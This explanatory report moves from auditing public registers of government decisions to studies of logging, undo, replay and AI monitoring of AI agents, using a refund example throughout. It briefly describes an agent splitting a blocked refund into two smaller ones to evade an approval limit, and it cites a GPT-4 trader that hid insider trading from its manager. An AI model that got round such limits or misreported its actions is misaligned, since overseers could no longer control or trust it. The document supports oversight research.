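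Readers of a register who have the power to demand documents can also fill some of its gaps. In April 2025 the senior opposition member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for the text of an arrangement for El Salvador to detain people deported from the United States. The reformed Act requires the department to report any non-binding deal that is requested in this way, and the department submitted the text in May. By then the arrangement was already in place. The senator also had to know that it existed, and in this case the secretary of state had announced it.

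Such a request cannot reach every deal. The Act exempts non-binding deals made under defence or intelligence powers, and the Defense Department has identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*. If an operator can put the same decision in either a reportable or an unreportable form, it can easily avoid publicity by choosing the unreportable one.

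The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes a stronger penalty. If the department reported an agreement late, the government could not spend money on carrying it out unless Congress voted to allow it. Congress has twice restricted funding, but the restriction ended as soon as the department sent in the text, so the department lost little by delaying. The proposal would be close to a lapse rule, because a missed deadline would stop the agreement from operating until Congress acted.

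### Registers as raw material for audits

A register can be worth keeping even if almost nobody reads it. Once they had the memos, three law professors and their assistants were enough to change how executive agreements are reported. This was what McCubbins and Schwartz call "police patrol" oversight, and it found problems that no injured party had reported.

Auditors also need a list to sample from. GAO sampled 156 of the documents the department had reported to Congress, and could estimate to within about six percentage points how often the department had published on time. An auditor who wants to re-examine 400 benefit suspensions likewise needs a complete list of suspensions. Without one, the office being audited can choose which files the auditor sees.

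A sample from the register can't reveal decisions that nobody entered. Hathaway and colleagues found missing memos only because they could compare the government's records with other databases. The welfare office's bank records provide a similar independent check. If 1,040 scheduled payments failed to go out in March and the register lists 1,000 suspensions, an auditor can ask about the other 40. Some claimants may have closed their accounts, but others may have lost money in a suspension that the system never recorded.

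GAO also recommended a simpler check, in which agencies would periodically confirm that they had submitted everything or had nothing to submit. The State Department e-mails agencies asking them to reply only if they have a non-binding deal to report, so it can't distinguish an agency with nothing to report from one that ignored the e-mail. The department rejected the recommendation, arguing that requiring agencies to attest to their own compliance would be unreasonable and perhaps unlawful.

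A register's size is less of an obstacle for an auditor than for a casual reader, because software can count surges, impossible dates and identical justifications across billions of entries. Tessa and colleagues also cite research that used language models to match moderation statements to the relevant clauses of a platform's terms. But to check whether decisions were right, an auditor needs the evidence behind the entries. A public entry can omit a claimant's name and payslips as long as it has a reference number that an authorised auditor can use to find the file, and the office keeps the file long enough for someone to ask for it.

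## Tests of logs, replay and undo for AI agents

An auditor who follows a register entry back to the file for evidence of how an AI agent made a decision may find dozens of steps in several programs. By then, some of the effects will already have reached other people. Researchers have begun to test whether a reviewer can reconstruct what the agent did, find the mistake and reverse the result. In most of these tests, the reviewer was another AI model.

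### One refund and one email

In a hypothetical case, an online shop lets an AI agent handle complaints about late deliveries. Relying on an outdated policy, the agent refunds a customer $120 instead of the $12 she is owed and emails her to confirm the amount. Twenty minutes later, an employee notices and cancels the payment before the bank sends it. However, the customer has already read the email and may have ordered something else because of it. The employee can send a correction but can't recall the original email.

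To deal with this properly, he needs a record of what the agent did, including the amount, the time and the text of the email. He also needs to know who allowed the agent to make refunds, up to what limit and under which policy. He has to trace the refund's other effects, because it may have changed the shop's accounts or the customer's loyalty points. Finally, he needs a way to undo each effect or compensate for it, and permission to use it while it still works.

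### What researchers and developers publish

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, checked how much of this an outsider can learn from 63 public documents about AI agents. Forty-six were research papers, and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
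| Tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A route to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(Rows that add up to 62 leave out one document to which the question did not apply.)

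Recovery meant a way to undo, pause, repair or compensate for an effect outside the agent. Retrying the task did not count, because an agent that repeats a mistaken refund adds to the error. The only clear route to a challenge came from work on contestable AI in general, not from a description of an agent. This matters for people like the customer, who never operated the agent and may have no reference number to cite when disputing what it did.

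The audit covers only what people publish, so it would miss any good undo tool that a company has never described. A paper about how well an agent writes code also has little reason to discuss complaints. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail instead of a representative sample, and they report no check by a second coder. Still, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey with a different focus, found a similar gap. It counts 27 works out of 435 that offer any way to roll back what an agent has done, and notes that undoing outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

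### What an undo command restores

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes: those that have no effect, those that can be undone exactly, those that can be compensated for, those that are hard to recover from, and those that are irreversible. Under its definition, an action can be undone exactly only if it meets three requirements: there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent (or whoever is acting) can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. For example, a confirmation email fails the third requirement once the customer opens it.

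Researchers disagree about how to class such an email. Waghmare and Sufi treat any message deliberately sent to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes a sent email as an action that a correction can compensate for. Both can be right, depending on the mistake. A second email largely fixes a wrong amount, but it can't undo the disclosure of another customer's address.

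Even an exact undo can erase work done after the agent acted, and the longer a reviewer waits, the more work it can destroy. Waghmare and Sufi had a program, acting as the agent, change a file, let a second writer edit it afterwards, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the second writer's work in all eight tests. A method that merges the two sets of changes removed only the agent's edit when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file alone when both had changed the same line. In a similar test, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had since added, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

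*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TaskVM, a system that labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and previews what a rollback would restore. In automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials. Two ordinary agents without a restore command failed to do so in all 8 of their combined trials. Across all 36 test tasks, TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the more successful of those two agents.

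Yang and colleagues then asked 37 people to compare TaskVM with a chat interface, using recorded runs so that the agent's results were the same in both. Participants felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM and trusted the agent more. The study did not measure whether they found more errors. Higher trust could be a drawback if an undo button fails in a third of cases.

A company can identify before deployment which actions cannot be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes pairing each action with a compensating action, a method database engineers call a saga. Actions without one would need explicit authorisation. This amounts to prior approval for irreversible actions, as the theory of later review suggests.

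Letting agents skip approval for actions they can undo may not reduce the number of approvals much. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs under a policy that requires a person's approval for every action the agent cannot undo exactly. The policy would have required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. It would also have stopped the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that the researchers could trace to one action, compared with 18 under the simpler rule. But people may tire of so many requests, as Anthropic's testers did with permission prompts.

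### When a log supports a verdict

Besides undoing the refund, the shop wants to know whether the agent broke a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions a log must meet to support a verdict. An auditor must be able to tell from the log what the agent did, in what context, whether the action complied with the rules and who was responsible. The auditor must also have grounds to believe that nobody has altered the log.

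A log can easily lose context. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $100. Its software blocks the $120 refund, so the agent issues two refunds of $60 instead. If the log lists only completed actions, the auditor sees two ordinary refunds and never learns that the agent got round the limit.

If the log records amounts and times but has no field for approvals, the auditor cannot tell whether a manager approved the $120. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts on a rule: complied, violated and undecidable. They show that the verdict is undecidable if every relevant entry lacks a field the rule depends on, however many events the log contains. Because nobody can recover facts the software didn't record, the shop has to choose the fields before the agent starts work.

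The paper also ranks logs by how well they resist tampering. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the next, the software can add entries but not delete or reorder them. A stronger log gives each entry a short code calculated partly from the previous entry's code, so changing one entry invalidates the codes from that point on. At the highest level, entries also carry digital signatures, which an outsider can verify without trusting the company.

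Good logs need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe a program that intercepts each action, checks it against the rules and adds a signed record. The program took a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, while the AI model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It recorded which agent carried out an action, but not always the full chain of people and agents that led to it.

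If the logs are missing, an auditor can recover only part of what happened. One method hides statistical signals in the text that each agent writes. When researchers removed all labels naming the agents, the method still attributed text to the right agent 22 to 24 percent of the time, compared with at most about 4 percent for other methods. It can help identify who wrote a text but not whether the text broke a rule, and someone has to install the signals beforehand.

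Research on trading agents falls well short of these conditions. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, asked whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single trade from the records that published studies keep. The reviewer would need the inputs with their times, the agent's stated reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the version of the model, and any human intervention. The most complete study recorded three of these five items, and only a handful of studies recorded when a person had approved or overridden an order. Like the audit of 63 documents, this work covers published research, not banks' private logs.

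A log that meets all five of Nian and colleagues' conditions still doesn't show that a decision was right. The researchers focus on rules that software can check, such as whether a manager approved a payment. To see that the customer should have received $12, the employee has to compare the delivery date with the current policy.

### Adding an approval without rewriting the log

If the manager decides the $120 refund was acceptable after all, the log needs to record that as well. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a design for this, named after the Italian contract under which one person acts for another. The company signs a digital mandate that lists the tools an agent may use, within what limits and for how long. A program between the agent and its tools checks every request against the mandate, then permits it, refuses it or holds it until a person confirms. Because every request passes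 through this program, the log doesn't depend, as many public registers do, on someone remembering to make an entry.

Mandato records ratification as a new entry. Suppose the program refuses the $120 refund at 10:02 because it exceeds the limit, and the manager approves it at 15:40. The software keeps the first entry unchanged and adds a second with the manager's signature. An auditor can see from the two times that the request went more than five hours without approval. If the shop had changed the first entry to "approved", the agent would appear to have had authority from the start. The law of agency does treat a ratified act as authorized from the start, but an auditor checking a ratification deadline needs to know when the manager approved the request.

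The design covers requests that the program refused or held, so it differs from review of a decision already in effect. In the example, the manager's signature settles the refund's status, but somebody presumably still has to pay it. A shop that lets its agent pay first could use the same kind of entry to confirm or reject each refund. It would also have to set a ratification deadline and decide whether a refund lapses or stands if nobody ratifies it in time.

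Nobody has tested Mandato with human reviewers. Racioppi calls it a system under construction and plans to measure, among other things, how long people take to confirm a request and how often they abandon one. Neither measure would show whether they notice a wrong refund. A signature proves who approved something and when, but the manager could have signed without reading the request. Racioppi acknowledges that the company could also suppress recent entries before an outside service has timestamped them.

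### Diagnosis afterwards or intervention during the run

A complete log may still be hard to interpret. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether AI models could find and fix the decisive mistake in failed runs by other AI agents in a simulated online shop. Those agents handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock, and could issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. The researchers collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, from tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts.

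In the first test, a reviewing model was given a whole run and told that the run had failed, but not why. It chose one step and a different action for the agent to take there. Five times, the software restored the shop to its state just before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue. For comparison, it did the same five times with the agent's original action. The score was the difference between the two success rates, so a reviewer got no credit if the agent would have recovered anyway.

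The 13 models scored between 32 and 51 percentage points. None of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Every model failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 failures.

In one run, which resembles the refund example, an agent had compensated a customer for late deliveries but sent an email that lacked required information. Nine models chose to replace the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one in five with the original. Another model instead raised one refund from €2.66 to €12.26, which made the outcome worse. The agent then failed every time, although it had succeeded in three of five attempts from the same point without that change.

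In the second test, five models reviewed runs in progress. They received the same 62 failing runs mixed with 25 that were going to succeed, all unlabelled. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, a model could let the action go ahead or replace it, but it could intervene only once per run. Each model intervened in at least 59 of the failing runs and in 1 to 8 of the successful ones. These interventions raised the success rate on the failing runs by 31 to 46 percentage points.

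Four models took both tests.

| Reviewing model | Gain from diagnosis after the run | Gain from intervention during the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45 points | 31 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37 points | 33 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 points | 46 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 points | 36 points |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's gap was larger than chance would easily explain. During live runs, it often stepped in early and made the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. A company could therefore end up with a poor live supervisor if it picks the model that best explains past failures.

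The table doesn't show that later review prevents as much harm as intervention. When a reviewer found the mistake after a run, the software rewound the whole shop, erasing the emails the agent had sent. This sets u, the share of caught errors that someone can still undo, to 1 in the correction formula. In a real shop, the diagnosis would be just as good, but the customer would already have read the email. The shop could still use the diagnosis to remove the outdated policy, so that the next customer gets the right amount.

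The reviewers in the first test also knew that something had gone wrong, which an official opening a random entry would not know. Every reviewer was an AI model, so the scores don't show how well people would do. The agents under review were small models making unintentional mistakes, and one of them produced 41 of the 62 failures.

Real systems are also harder to replay. Canale and Soulis could check that every recorded step produced the same result as before, but Ren and colleagues cite tests in which the most advanced models repeated their decision on identical inputs only 50 to 96 percent of the time. For example, if a shop's agent paid a $120 refund and a rerun gives $12, the rerun does not explain the original payment.

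### Finding the decision that matters in a long task

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how well AI monitors pick out the choices a user would want to check in a long programming task. One of their three tests used 100 real sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. The researchers cut off each record just before the objection and asked the monitor which decision needed the user's attention and where the evidence was.

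Eight models read these records and identified at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34 to 55 percent of sessions, depending on the model. Averaged over three of the models, the figure fell from 67 percent for the shortest third of sessions to 42 percent for the longest third.

The researchers then used ordinary software, with no judgement involved, to group the entries in the records into requests, actions and responses, arrange them by task and link each one to its source. With the reorganised records, the models found the right evidence in 37 to 61 percent of sessions. The gain was modest but appeared for all eight models.

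In another test, the researchers made five changes to a program's behaviour that its existing tests did not detect, and the monitor had to find them. This resembles the outdated policy problem, where every step works but the result is still wrong. Most models located the changes better with the reorganised evidence, but some of these were no better at explaining what had changed.

This study tested AI models as reviewers, and other AI models graded part of their work. People only checked the reference answers, so it is unknown whether a person would find more errors with the reorganised record. In the earlier user studies of an agent that operates a computer, a clearer display did not make people meaningfully more accurate.

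### AI-written summaries for reviewers

The session records in Sun and colleagues' study averaged about 54,000 tokens. In ordinary English, that would be around 40,000 words and take more than two and a half hours to read. Shops are unlikely to pay someone to read that much for each refund, so reviewers will often rely on an AI-written summary.

The agent that did the work may also write the summary. For the refund, it might write: "Compensated the customer $120 for late delivery and confirmed by email." This is true, but the employee would have to know the current policy to suspect a mistake. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a short account can hide the decisive step, and that an agent may end up both explaining and checking its own action. The summary may also be false. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure, traded on an insider tip in most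 runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager.

A second AI system avoids some of these problems, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. In TaskVM, the agent and the verifier worked separately but used the same model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that both could make the same error. If the log contains only the outdated policy, even a very different model may conclude that $120 was correct.

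Ren and colleagues propose an audit agent that works only from records it cannot change and cites a record for every statement. A reviewer could then open the policy behind the $120 and check its date. This makes false statements easier to catch but helps less with omissions, because a summary that leaves out the policy won't cite it either.

Summaries can still be worth using, because they let a person cover far more cases. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours for 150 runs. If she needs 40 minutes to read a complete log, she gets through 15 of them, a tenth of the total, and if she catches 40 percent of the errors she sees, she finds 4 percent of all errors. If a summary takes her 4 minutes, she can cover all 150. Say the summaries mention the decisive step for 60 percent of the errors, and she recognises half of those. She then finds 30 percent. (All these rates are assumptions.)

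However, reviewers who read summaries miss different errors from those who read complete logs. Someone who reads complete logs misses errors mainly because she hasn't opened the file or wasn't paying attention, so she may still catch another error of the same kind. But if the summarising tool never mentions which policy the agent used, a reviewer who relies on it will miss every refund based on an outdated policy, however carefully she reads. The low reversal rate would then make the agent look accurate.

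To test for this, the shop can have her read a few randomly chosen complete logs each week and record her ruling on each before she sees the summary. If she finds errors that the summaries left out, the shop knows what to change in the tool and which past refunds to check again. It can also plant runs with known mistakes and count how many appear in the summaries she reads. Three complete logs would take two of her ten hours, and she could still read 120 summaries in the other eight.
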